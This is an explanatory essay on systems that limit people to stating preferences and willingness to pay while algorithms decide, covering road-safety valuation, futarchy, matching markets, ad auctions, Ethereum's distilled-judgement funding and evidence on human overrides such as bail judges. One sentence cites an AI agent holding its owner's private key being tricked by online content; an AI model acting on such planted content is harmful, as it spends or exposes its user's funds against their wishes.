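# Limiting Human Judgement to Preferences and Willingness to Pay in Algorithmic Decisions, and the Transparency of the Human Inputs That Remain

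## What does it mean to limit people to preferences and willingness to pay?

In a preference-only system, people supply goals, preferences or prices, and algorithms do the rest of the decision-making. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure, from a one-line formula to a large AI model, that turns inputs into a prediction or a decision. For example, a city's residents might say that they want fewer road deaths and state the most money they would each give up to get that, which economists call their willingness to pay. Software then forecasts the effects of each possible road project, compares the projects and chooses one.

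Supporters of such systems point out that people often predict badly and have little time to make good decisions. Critics doubt that people can accurately state what they want. They also object that prices give the rich more say, and some think a person should be responsible for certain decisions.

### Four parts of a decision

A decision has a goal (what someone wants), a prediction (what each option would lead to), a weighing (how much of one good thing to give up for another) and an authority (who can change the result). In ordinary life, one person tends to supply all four without noticing. A doctor who recommends surgery has guessed what the patient cares about, predicted the outcome with and without the operation, weighed pain now against mobility later, and can still change the recommendation.

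A preference-only system divides these tasks between people and algorithms. People still set the goal and state the prices used to weigh outcomes. Algorithms make the predictions and do the arithmetic. In the strict version, nobody may override the result by replacing the recommended decision with a different one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) instead separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These stages follow the machine's output, so the goal has no separate place among them. But they do show that a good forecast doesn't confer any authority. For example, a system can forecast that a barrier would save lives without recommending that it be built, and it can recommend building the barrier without ordering the contractor to start.

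### A road barrier

Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, and each would pay $80 a year to cut their own yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If everyone got that reduction, there would be, on average, one fewer death a year, and the residents together would pay $8 million a year for it. So the system values each death avoided at $8 million. That figure is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

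The city is considering a barrier on a dangerous bend. A model predicts that it would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, or one every twenty years. The barrier costs $300,000 a year.

- Value of one death avoided: 100,000 × $80 = $8,000,000
- Yearly benefit of the barrier: 0.05 × $8,000,000 = $400,000
- Yearly surplus: $400,000 − $300,000 = $100,000

The city builds the barrier. But the surplus disappears if willingness to pay falls to $60, because 0.05 × $6 million is exactly $300,000. At $59 the benefit is $295,000 and the city doesn't build the barrier, although nothing about the road has changed. The city also decides against it if willingness to pay stays at $80 but the forecast drops below 0.0375 deaths prevented a year. The benefit is proportional to both willingness to pay and the forecast, so cutting either by a quarter eliminates the surplus.

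The residents contributed only the $80 figure. They never saw the bend, and they can change the outcome only by answering the survey differently.

They didn't do all of the weighing either, because whoever designed the rule made two of the choices. Spread over the whole city, the barrier cuts each resident's risk by 1 in 2 million, and the system counts $4 of benefit and $3 of cost for each of them. Nobody asked them about a risk that small, and the rule assumes that a twentieth of the protection is worth a twentieth of the money. It also takes an average, so the city would build the same barrier if half the residents would pay $160 and the other half nothing.

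### In, on and over the loop

Engineers use prepositions to describe the human role in an automated system. A person *in* the loop must approve, or may change, each decision. For example, a traffic engineer signs off on every barrier. A person *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in, so the engineer sees the list of approved projects and can halt one. A person *over* the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in bulk, without handling individual cases. People use this term more loosely than the first two. A person *out of* the loop has no part in running the system.

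A preference-only system puts the public over the loop, with nobody in it or on it. Even "over" slightly overstates the residents' role, because a supervisor over the loop could normally rewrite the rule, whereas the residents can only change a number that goes into it.

The labels describe a person's formal position and are a poor guide to how much thinking that person does. At a Canadian parliamentary committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, a questioner took up a witness's term, "quasi-automation", and worried about cases where people are in the loop only for the minimum amount of contact. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day is in the loop but may contribute almost nothing. A system with no clerk could easily contain more human thought if it runs on prices that people have considered carefully.

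*Automated decision-making*, a conceptual paper that draws on economics, law and management theory and makes no measurements, recommends leaving people out of the loop for quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm. It recommends keeping a person in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues, and leaving decisions that require high transparency to humans. By that test, the decision about the barrier needs an engineer, since lives depend on it and the forecast is uncertain. A supporter of the preference-only system could answer that the city has hundreds of such bends and that, taken together, they are routine. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result depends a good deal on whether the test is applied to a single bend or the whole programme.

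### Who proposes it, and how far they go

Few proposers would remove people from every decision, and they disagree about which parts people should give up.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a clear split between choosing goals and predicting which policies would achieve them. In *Futarchy*, Hanson (2000) argued that familiar forms of government often fail because they ignore people who know the relevant facts. Putting those experts in charge would not help, he thought, since they might then look after themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He proposed that elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, while betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when a market clearly estimated that it would increase expected welfare. Hanson thought gross domestic product might be good enough as a measure, and that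 representatives could improve on it by including factors such as health, leisure and inequality.

Futarchy still relies on human judgement. The forecasts come from human speculators, and a voter who disagrees with the market's forecast for a policy can bet against it. The representatives also do far more than state a preference, since they do most of the weighing when they decide how much leisure counts against income. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) covers thirty-three design issues, which gives some idea of how much work it would take to put the slogan into practice.

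Jaan Tallinn (2017), a co-founder of Skype, described a much larger use, a "global preference discovery mechanism" that would find out what humanity as a whole wants. AI developers could then show that they were working towards the future it indicated, rather than just one they personally liked. Eventually he wanted it to converge on something that could safely guide a superhuman AI. The authority to change a result matters far more at that scale than it does for one bend in a road.

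In *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*, Ozzie Gooen (2021), who works on tools for estimation, guessed that software might take over most of today's common decisions within about thirty years. He leaned towards thinking this would be good, but he wrote the piece in about five hours and called it uncertain. His first examples were small decisions, such as what to order in a restaurant, which dentist to use, and whether to accept a salesman's home loan. He borrowed the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Software only makes suggestions and adds information at the low levels, where he would start, and makes the decisions at the high levels. The high levels go beyond a preference-only system in one respect, because software that orders someone's dinner may predict what they want instead of asking.

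Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson approach the question as writers on technology and business. Their book *Machine, Platform, Crowd* criticises what they call the standard partnership, in which computers handle the arithmetic and records while people exercise judgement. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes their alternatives at length. They propose keeping a person as a common-sense check in some cases, removing people entirely in others, and sometimes inverting the partnership by turning human judgements into numbers and feeding them to a model. For instance, an interviewer would score a candidate from 1 to 10, and the model would use that score as one input among many. Where people can still override the algorithm, McAfee and Brynjolfsson want companies to track whether the overrides lead to better decisions.

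The interviewer's score, though, is mostly a judgement of fact about how well the candidate would do the job. Hanson keeps judgements of fact out of the vote but lets anyone bet on theirs in the market. McAfee and Brynjolfsson would collect people's beliefs directly and use a formula to weight them.

Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural economics, responds to the evidence on human error with satire. *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published in Behavioral Scientist, is set in a world where algorithms have always made the decisions and courts, lenders and universities are starting to deploy a risky new technology, the human being. Collins asks that humans meet four standards before they are deployed: avoiding bias, transparency, consistency and scientific excellence. The satire thus puts the burden of proof on human judgement instead of on algorithms. Collins treats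 the human mind as a black box whose explanations often fail to give the true basis for a decision, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to people for the sake of transparency. He allows that humans are good at spotting anomalies and can be held accountable. He also admits that some apparent human bias is really an observer's mistake about what the decision maker was trying to achieve. This admission matters because an algorithm built on the same mistake would consistently pursue the wrong goal.

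Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, comes closest to the idea of asking people for a few well-considered bits of information and leaving the many decisions to AI. His *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014) presented Hanson's scheme to people building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies that manage shared funds through code and members' votes. In February 2026 he proposed personal AI agents. According to Particle News' *Vitalik Buterin details AI plan to reinforce decentralized governance*, each agent would learn its user's preferences, vote on many proposals, and refer an issue to the user when it was both important and uncertain.

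*Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, illustrates a similar division of labour with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade, grades only 100 and leaves the rest to AI. The author was running two competitions on this pattern, one to divide money among open-source software projects and one to identify digital wallets run by bots. Unlike the residents with their $80, the teacher never states a price. Her grades reflect both what she values in an essay and her judgement of what each essay contains, and a model has to infer her standard from them.

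Using willingness to pay to measure preferences is in some tension with Buterin's view of governance. In a post of 12 February 2026 that LunarCrush reproduces, he wrote that the "preference-setting" part of a governance system should not be financialised, though other parts may be if they are accountable to it. He therefore strongly opposed letting people gain a say in governance by putting up money. But the post was about a different kind of stake, a deposit that users lose for abuse, such as sending an AI provider a query that breaks its terms of service, so it doesn't settle what he would think of a survey about road risk.

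Buterin also rejects a full handover to AI, and Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him calling the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian. Later that month he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, as ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reported. A preference-only system can lengthen that distance, since the residents who name a price may wait years to see which bends got barriers. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) gave the example of an agent that holds its owner's private key so it can pay for coffee, and is then tricked by something on the internet. He wants users to work out which actions an agent may take alone and which need human confirmation.

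### The argument from scarce attention

According to Traders Union, Buterin said that DAOs and democracies suffer mainly from a shortage of attention. If so, there is a good case for people using their attention to decide what they want. They face far more choices than they have time to think about, so the alternative to an algorithm is usually a rushed guess or the wishes of whoever came to the meeting, rather than careful human judgement. Facts differ from case to case, but what people want carries over, so one considered answer about goals can be used in thousands of decisions. People also know things about their own wants that no expert knows, whereas they rarely know more than experts about crash rates.

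Suppose the city makes 1,000 safety decisions a year and a resident can spare two hours for them. She could spend about seven seconds on each decision, or she could spend the two hours considering how much a lower risk of death is worth to her. If all 100,000 residents spent three minutes considering the barrier, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the consultation would cost $100,000 and use up the barrier's entire first-year surplus. A survey about the value of safety might cost as much, but the city could use the results in all 1,000 decisions.

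Gooen argues that, for personal decisions, a recommendation doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a mediocre choice that someone agonized over, and that time saved on choosing a dentist can go to larger problems.

The scarcity of attention is a strong argument against asking everybody about everything, but hardly any city does that. It is a much weaker argument against the traffic engineer's review, which might take an hour per barrier and already saves residents' attention because they leave the matter to her. To justify removing her too, a proposer needs separate evidence that her overrides make decisions worse, or at least no better.

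People's choices partly fit the case for cheap decisions. *Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) gave participants scenarios in which either a human or an algorithm could decide. When the algorithm cost less than the human, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the costs were equal, according to University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions*. Participants also tended to stick with the default, which makes it harder to tell what they preferred. More of them chose the human as the stakes rose from a gift card for coffee to a traffic ticket of several hundred dollars. If that pattern continues at higher stakes, many residents would want the engineer to decide whether a dangerous bend gets a barrier.

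## How can an algorithm turn preferences into decisions?

Deciding on the road barrier took only a multiplication and a subtraction, because the whole city would share one barrier and a model could forecast its effect. Many decisions are harder. For example, thirty people may want the same hospital job, or nobody may have a forecast that the others trust. Economists and, more recently, blockchain developers have designed rules for such cases, which differ considerably in how much they leave for people to do.

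### Matching people to places

In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, applicants rank places, places rank applicants, and an algorithm assigns applicants to places. Suppose three new doctors are looking for jobs and three hospitals have one job each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
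| Chloe | Lake | City | Hill |
| City hospital | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Lake hospital | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Hill hospital | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Chloe applies to Lake. City holds on to Ben for now and rejects Ana. Lake holds on to Chloe.
2. Ana applies to Lake, which prefers her to Chloe and drops Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and drops Ben.
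4. Ben applies to Hill, which has nobody yet. Everyone now has a place, so the matches become final.

Ana goes to Lake, Ben to Hill and Chloe to City. Ben would rather be at City, but City prefers Chloe, so it has no reason to make a private deal with him.

Ana lost nothing by trying City first, because Lake could still replace Chloe with her in the next round. Suppose instead that every acceptance were final. Ben would take City and Chloe would take Lake in the first round, and Ana would end up at Hill. She could have got Lake by falsely ranking it first. Boston assigned school places in roughly this way until 2005, which rewarded parents who knew how to rank schools strategically.

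Under deferred acceptance, each place compares applicants using its own list and ignores how high they ranked it. So Ana can't improve her chances at Lake by ranking it higher. But an applicant could hurt herself by submitting a false list. If Chloe moved City to the bottom of hers because she thought it wouldn't take her, she would apply to Hill in round 3 and stay there, although City would have accepted her. Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, proved that an applicant can't get a better place by submitting a false list, whatever the others submit. The proof doesn't apply to the hospitals, which can sometimes gain by misranking applicants. It also assumes that applicants can list as many places as they like. New York City long let students list only 12 high school programmes, so a student who was unlikely to get into any of her 12 favourites had a reason to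 replace one with a safer choice.

The National Resident Matching Program uses a version of this algorithm to place new doctors in American residencies, with changes for couples who want jobs near each other. New York and Boston use it to assign students to schools. Applicants supply a ranking and no longer decide whether to accept an offer or hold out for a better one. Interviewing and ranking applicants still takes hospitals a lot of human judgement, but software can do that too. *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) describes an MBA course in which student teams ranked 31 company projects and a language model scored the students on the companies' behalf.

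A ranking also leaves out how much someone prefers one option to another, so an algorithm that uses only rankings can miss an assignment that is better for everyone. Suppose three workers all rank task A above B and B above C. On a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, Dev and Eli value B at only 0.1, while Fay values it at 0.9. Their rankings are identical, so the algorithm can do little better than an equal lottery, which is worth about 0.37 on average to Dev and Eli and 0.63 to Fay. But if Fay takes B for certain and Dev and Eli toss a coin for A, their average rises to 0.5 and she gets 0.9. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a market that can produce such trades. Everyone gets the same budget of play money and spends it on chances at each option.

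Few people could write down those values for 50 tasks. Rusak and colleagues therefore asked 781 online workers to describe their tastes in a short text, which a language model used to score each task. The model compared getting the task for certain with a gamble between the worker's favourite and least favourite tasks. A task scored 0.7 if the model estimated that the worker would find it as good as a 70% chance of the favourite and a 30% chance of the least favourite.

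Two days later, 704 of the workers chose between tasks that different methods had assigned to them, without knowing which method had assigned which task. One method, the Hylland-Zeckhauser market, used the model's numbers. Another went through the workers in random order and gave each the remaining task they had ranked highest. When many workers wanted the same tasks, they chose the market's assignments much more often than when tastes differed, but they still chose the random-order assignments most often. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that participants prefer the model's matches when competition is heavy. The market still did well for a method that needed only a short text and a favourite from each worker, especially since most workers had left much of their long rankings unsorted.

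### Bids and advertising

When people compete for something they can pay for, an auction can decide who gets it using a single number from each person. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $100 to Gina. The table shows what she gains or loses with three possible bids.

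| Highest rival bid | Gina bids $80 | Gina bids $100 | Gina bids $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Wins, gains $30 | Wins, gains $30 | Wins, gains $30 |
| $90 | Loses the ticket, $0 | Wins, gains $10 | Wins, gains $10 |
| $110 | Loses the ticket, $0 | Loses the ticket, $0 | Wins, loses $10 |

In every row, bidding $100 is at least as good for Gina as the other bids. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so bidding lower can only lose her a ticket she wanted at that price, and bidding higher can only win her one for more than she wanted to pay. She therefore doesn't need to guess what anyone else will bid. If the winner paid her own bid, Gina would have to bid less than $100 to gain anything, and she would have to guess the other bids to decide how much less.

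So Gina states her willingness to pay, and the rule sets the price. She needs to know what the ticket is worth to her. She also needs an honest auctioneer, because a seller who saw her bid could submit a fake bid of $99 to raise the price she pays.

Online advertising takes the idea much further. Search engines and social networks run an auction whenever someone opens a page with room for an advertisement. Advertisers used to set their own bids, often a separate one for each search phrase. Now many state a goal and a daily budget, and the platform's software sets the bids. Say a shoe shop will pay $40 for each sale. If the software predicts that a particular viewer has a 2% chance of buying, it bids 0.02 × $40 = $0.80. For a viewer with a 0.5% chance, it bids $0.20. If the budget looks likely to run out by noon, the software might cut every bid by a fifth, so $0.80 becomes $0.64.

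The software also handles the tactical bidding that Vickrey's auction would make unnecessary. Because a search page has several advertising slots, the best bid may be lower than the true value. Suppose a click is worth $10 to the shop, the top slot brings 100 clicks and the next one 90, and two rivals bid $8 and $3 a click. Bidding $10 wins the top slot at $8 a click, for a gain of 100 × $2 = $200. Bidding $5 wins the lower slot at $3 a click, for a gain of 90 × $7 = $630. The shop can tell the software what a click is worth and let it work out the lower bid.

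Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, also chooses where advertisements appear across Google's services and assembles them from the advertiser's text and pictures. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to go further by the end of 2026, letting a business supply just a product picture and a budget while AI made the advertisement and chose who would see it. The business owner would decide little besides what to sell and how much to spend.

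One problem is that the platform sells the space, sets the bids and often counts the sales. An advertisement also doesn't always cause the sale that follows it. Suppose the software shows the shop's advertisement to people who already have shoes in their online basket. A hundred of them buy, and the shop pays $4,000. If 95 would have bought anyway, the shop has paid $800 for each extra sale, although its account shows $40. To find that out, the shop would have to withhold the advertisement from a random group and compare purchases between the two groups.

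### Futarchy

Robin Hanson's futarchy uses prices to forecast what a policy would do. Suppose a town is considering a charge for driving into the centre, and its representatives have defined an index of local welfare from 0 to 100. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 for each point of next year's index, in one market for the case where the town adopts the charge and in another for the case where it doesn't. Hanson suggests using "called-off bets", which means that if a market's condition isn't met, its trades are void and everyone gets their money back.

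If the contract trades at $62 in the "charge" market and $58 in the "no charge" market, the town adopts the charge. Someone who bought at $62 then makes $4 if the index reaches 66 and loses $7 if it reaches only 55, so traders have a reason to bet on what they believe will happen, whether or not they like the charge. Voters, through their representatives, choose the measure but no longer decide on the charge.

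Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports on a trial that ran from March to June 2025 on Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. Forecasters and the network's usual grants council each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens apiece. The trial measured how much the money users had deposited with each project grew over 84 days. The forecasters traded with play money, and 430 of them remained after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

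The forecasters and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the forecasters' five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five, mostly because of one project that had missed the council's top five by a single point. The forecasters found the two best performers but also picked the worst. They expected their five picks to add $239 million in total, about $200 million more than they did, and their favourite added nothing. Optimism suggests that people trading with play money had no reason to avoid inflated forecasts, and that some may have traded to steer the grants.

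Someone, apparently a council member, complained in a reply to the findings that the council had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet and made a poor control group, and suggested that a random selection would have been better. The organisers answered that the council had been free to collect applications as usual. Only three projects on each side differed, so the trial can't settle which method is better. It does suggest that a market can rank options usefully even when its forecasts are far too high.

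The forecasters had ranked projects by how much they would grow, not by how much a grant would help them. In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, asked about the grant's effect. Each of four lending services had two markets forecasting its deposits, one if it was funded and one if it was not, and the service with the largest gap between the two forecasts would get $100,000. *Case Study* (Geer, 2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days and that Morpho won. Its deposits came out 11.8% above the "funded" forecast. But nobody could observe what Morpho would have done without the grant, so the other forecast could not be tested. Insiders also had more influence than the foundation had expected.

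These are small sums, but futarchy has spread. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026.

These markets have the same difficulty with cause and effect as the shoe shop. Suppose the driving charge would always lower the town's index by 2 points. Without the charge, the index would be 70 if the town's finances are good and 50 if they are bad, and the two are equally likely. The council will adopt the charge only if a confidential audit shows that the finances are good. Traders who know this will pay $68 in the "charge" market and $50 in the "no charge" market, so the charge appears to raise the index by 18 points when it would lower it by 2. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts the general point that a decision maker needs to know what each option would cause, while these markets estimate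 what to expect if someone chooses it.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the decision depended on prices alone, with no council and no secret audit, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market in a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market.

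Coin A is the better choice. But suppose traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the markets close. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and earlier buyers will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1. Buying B is then almost risk-free, so people will pay far more than 60 cents for it. Someone later ran this game as a real market, and B traded well above A while traders still didn't know which kind of coin it was.

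In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices like these are biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them. He thinks the bias arises when new information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. He would therefore let insiders trade, and announce the time of the decision only just before it. If nobody knows when the right time to decide will be, he would hold a new market at each step, with waiting as one of the options. This looks workable for a grant that an organisation awards on a set afternoon, but it would be harder for a policy that officials can delay for months while news keeps coming in.

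Random decisions would also remove the bias. The town could decide by coin toss one time in twenty and let only the bets on those decisions stand, but it would then sometimes adopt a policy that everyone expected to fail. Dynomight accepts that remedies exist, warns that all of them have drawbacks, and would still like to see more of these markets, as one piece of evidence among others.

People can also exploit the rule. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value. It concludes that markets based on the price of an organisation's own token still need human reviewers.

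### Distilled human judgement

Futarchy needs an outcome that someone can measure. Nobody can measure how much credit each piece of free software deserves for Ethereum's success, so Buterin's "distilled human judgement" uses the opinions of a jury instead:

1. Jurors compare a small sample of pairs. For example, one says that project B deserves 4 times as much credit as project A.
2. Anyone may submit a full list of credit shares for all the projects. Most people would use AI to produce one.
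3. An algorithm scores each list against the jurors' answers and looks for the mix of lists that fits them best.
4. The winning mix divides the money, including among projects that no juror looked at.

The score for each comparison is the squared difference between two logarithms:

penalty = (ln(ratio in the list) − ln(ratio from the juror))²

If the juror says B deserves 4 times as much credit as A and a list gives B 2 times as much, the penalty is (ln 2 − ln 4)², or about 0.48. A list that gives B 8 times as much gets the same penalty, because it is also off by a factor of two. A list that gives A twice as much credit as B gets a penalty of about 4.3.

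A mix of lists can fit better than any single list. Suppose one list gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 16, and the algorithm averages their logarithms. With two thirds of the weight on the first list and one third on the second, the mix gives a ratio of exactly 4, which matches the comparison, so the penalty is zero. A real mix has to fit hundreds of comparisons at once, so its penalty is never zero.

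Jurors compare projects but don't decide any project's share of the money. In a trial in late 2025, they made about 700 comparisons between 45 software projects, and 30 entries competed to match them. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers then divided the money using only the winning model. They also used that model to choose 80 of 201 candidates to compete in a later round worth $350,000, then removed some by hand.

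The $350,000 round replaced the contest with a market. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, explains that traders bet on what the jury would say about a project, and that the jury checks only some of the answers. Traders don't know which ones, so they have to take all of them seriously. A committee of three decides which jurors' comparisons count, which gives its members more power than any juror.

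The method depends on the jurors, whose results have been mixed. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 early comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's core projects, they picked the same winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a more varied set of supporting software, they agreed 89% of the time. These figures rest on only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively. kronosapiens also found little sign that jurors who thought for longer decided better, and recommends faster and more numerous comparisons. But there were no right answers to check the decisions against, so the data show only that long and short deliberation led to similar choices.

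Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jurors, describes an extreme case in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it, and Solidity ended up with roughly a quarter of all the funding. The squared penalty helps explain how one answer can have so much influence. A list that put the ratio at 2 would get a penalty of about 39 for that comparison, about 80 times the penalty it would get if the juror had answered 4. Fitting the one extreme answer can therefore matter more than fitting dozens of sensible ones. For the market, the organisers switched to the Huber loss, a formula in which large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square.

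Jurors liked the project summaries in Niemerg's app, which also shows them an AI model's suggested winner and ratio. He had told the model to depart from an existing set of weights less than 10% of the time. He meant the suggestion as an anchor that jurors could dispute, but if they mostly accept it, the contest will reward lists for agreeing with an earlier algorithm. Jurors were also hard to find, even though the method requires far less human attention than judging every project would. Buterin promoted the app, but after about three months only around 20 people had completed the whole process.

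Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) describes a real-money market in which 113 people predicted how the company's technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films on a scale from 0 to 100. He watched five of them. The market's estimates were off by 32 points on average, compared with 38 for scores from a film-rating site and 19 for ChatGPT with access to his past ratings.

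Kleros calls the market's lead over the rating site a real signal, but someone who guessed 50 for every film would have been wrong by only 22 points. Part of the reason may be that Lesaege had to watch the three films with the highest estimates, and the highest estimates in a group are often too high. Five films are too few to reject the method, but the best predictor was the one that had the most information about the judge's past decisions. This suggests that a good record of someone's judgements may predict their decisions better than a crowd of traders can.

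### Agents that shop and negotiate

One person can divide the work with a software agent in the same way. In November 2025, Google introduced a tool that tracks a product's price and offers to buy the product once the price falls to the user's stated willingness to pay. The user then confirms the purchase. Walmart has used software from Pactum to negotiate discounts and payment terms with suppliers, within limits that its staff set beforehand.

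A maximum price is rarely enough for an agent to choose between offers. Suppose one shop sells a desk for $480 with delivery on Friday, and another sells it for $455 with delivery the following Tuesday. If having the desk by Friday is worth $30 to the buyer, the agent should choose the more expensive shop, because $480 − $30 is less than $455, but if it's worth only $20, the agent should choose the cheaper one. An agent that doesn't know how much the earlier delivery is worth to the buyer has to guess.

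People also need to separate firm limits from things they would trade away. The workers in the experiment by Rusak and colleagues often did this unprompted. One ruled out any task that needed a microphone or webcam, but said that pay of at least a dollar was a preference, not a requirement. A ranking of 50 tasks wouldn't reveal the difference. The difference matters even more for an agent, which will come across products its user has never seen.

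A user needs to tell a negotiating agent what they will do if the talks fail. A bicycle seller who already has a $300 offer should say so, or the agent may settle for $280. The user also needs to say whether the agent may bluff, and that it mustn't reveal the lowest price they would accept. Finally, the user has to say what the agent may do without asking. For instance, it might be free to spend up to $50 but have to check before it buys anything non-refundable or signs up for a monthly payment.

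## Do people improve decisions when they can override an algorithm?

One reason to keep the traffic engineer is that she might catch the algorithm's mistakes, but she might also replace good recommendations with bad ones. Most of the evidence on which happens more often comes from other fields, especially bail courts. In one large American city, most judges made decisions less accurate by overriding an algorithm, though a minority made them more accurate. A trial elsewhere found that using an algorithm alone would have led to needlessly harsh decisions.

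### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. He found between 16 and 20 usable comparisons, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions with much more data. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on how the data were analysed. A 2006 review of counselling and mental health by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for formulas. The usual summary of this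 literature, which Collins (2017) gives in *Humans vs algorithms*, is that people outperform even fairly simple statistical methods in few fields.

Many of these formulas were crude. In 1982, John Carroll and colleagues followed parolees for a year, during which about a quarter got into trouble again. Parole interviewers had rated each person beforehand, but none of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with any outcome, which made them close to useless as predictions. A formula using three background facts did better, although the interviewers had those facts too. The exact weights in such a formula often matter little. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that weighting every relevant fact equally can work nearly as well as using the best weights. Much of a formula's advantage therefore comes from using the right facts in the same way every time.

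Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he broke his leg that morning. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is private information, meaning a fact about the case that the person knows but that isn't among the algorithm's inputs.

Early studies cited in *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments*, a forum post, found that experts who were free to depart from a formula did so far too often. Some of their exceptions were justified, but they would have done better to follow the formula every time.

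### The same person, asked twice

A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while people often don't. *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, by Grimstad and Jørgensen, reports that programmers' estimates differed from their own earlier estimates of the same work, not from each other's, by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. Collins gives the same 71% figure in his satire in Behavioral Scientist, but describes it as the median difference between programmers' estimates of the time needed for the same project.

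Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced programmers to estimate how many hours various tasks would take. The programmers attended three sessions about a month apart, and six of the sixty tasks came up twice. For each repeated task, the researchers calculated the percentage by which the larger estimate exceeded the smaller. One programmer estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30, a difference of 167%. The typical difference was 50%, but it fell to 36% when the researchers compared each programmer's totals for the six tasks, because some of the errors cancelled out.

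A sample of seven is too small to show how inconsistent programmers are in general. Inconsistency also doesn't guarantee that a formula will be more accurate. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a review of fifteen studies in which experts typically estimated software projects at least as accurately as formal models did. They suggest this may be because the models need a lot of expert judgement as input.

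Collins also reports a correlation of only 0.63 between pathologists' first and second ratings of the same biopsy, which means the first rating accounts for about 40% of the variation in the second. Collins doesn't name the study behind this number. Sissons (1975), in *Agreement and disagreement between pathologists in histological diagnosis*, found significant differences between the same pathologist's repeated observations of bone tumours, which supports the claim that pathologists are inconsistent but not the exact figure. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on repeated judgements and found that consistency varied by field, with weather forecasters far more consistent than stockbrokers, and that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager".

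Inconsistency is a particular problem for overrides. If the engineer rejects a barrier on Thursday that she would have approved on Monday, her veto makes the result depend partly on chance. She can still improve decisions, but only if her knowledge helps more than her inconsistency hurts.

### Bail judges in a large city

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which the paper calls misconduct. Bail is an unusually good test because this goal is fixed and measurable.

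An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, and recommended jail for about 16% of them. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended jailing, and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

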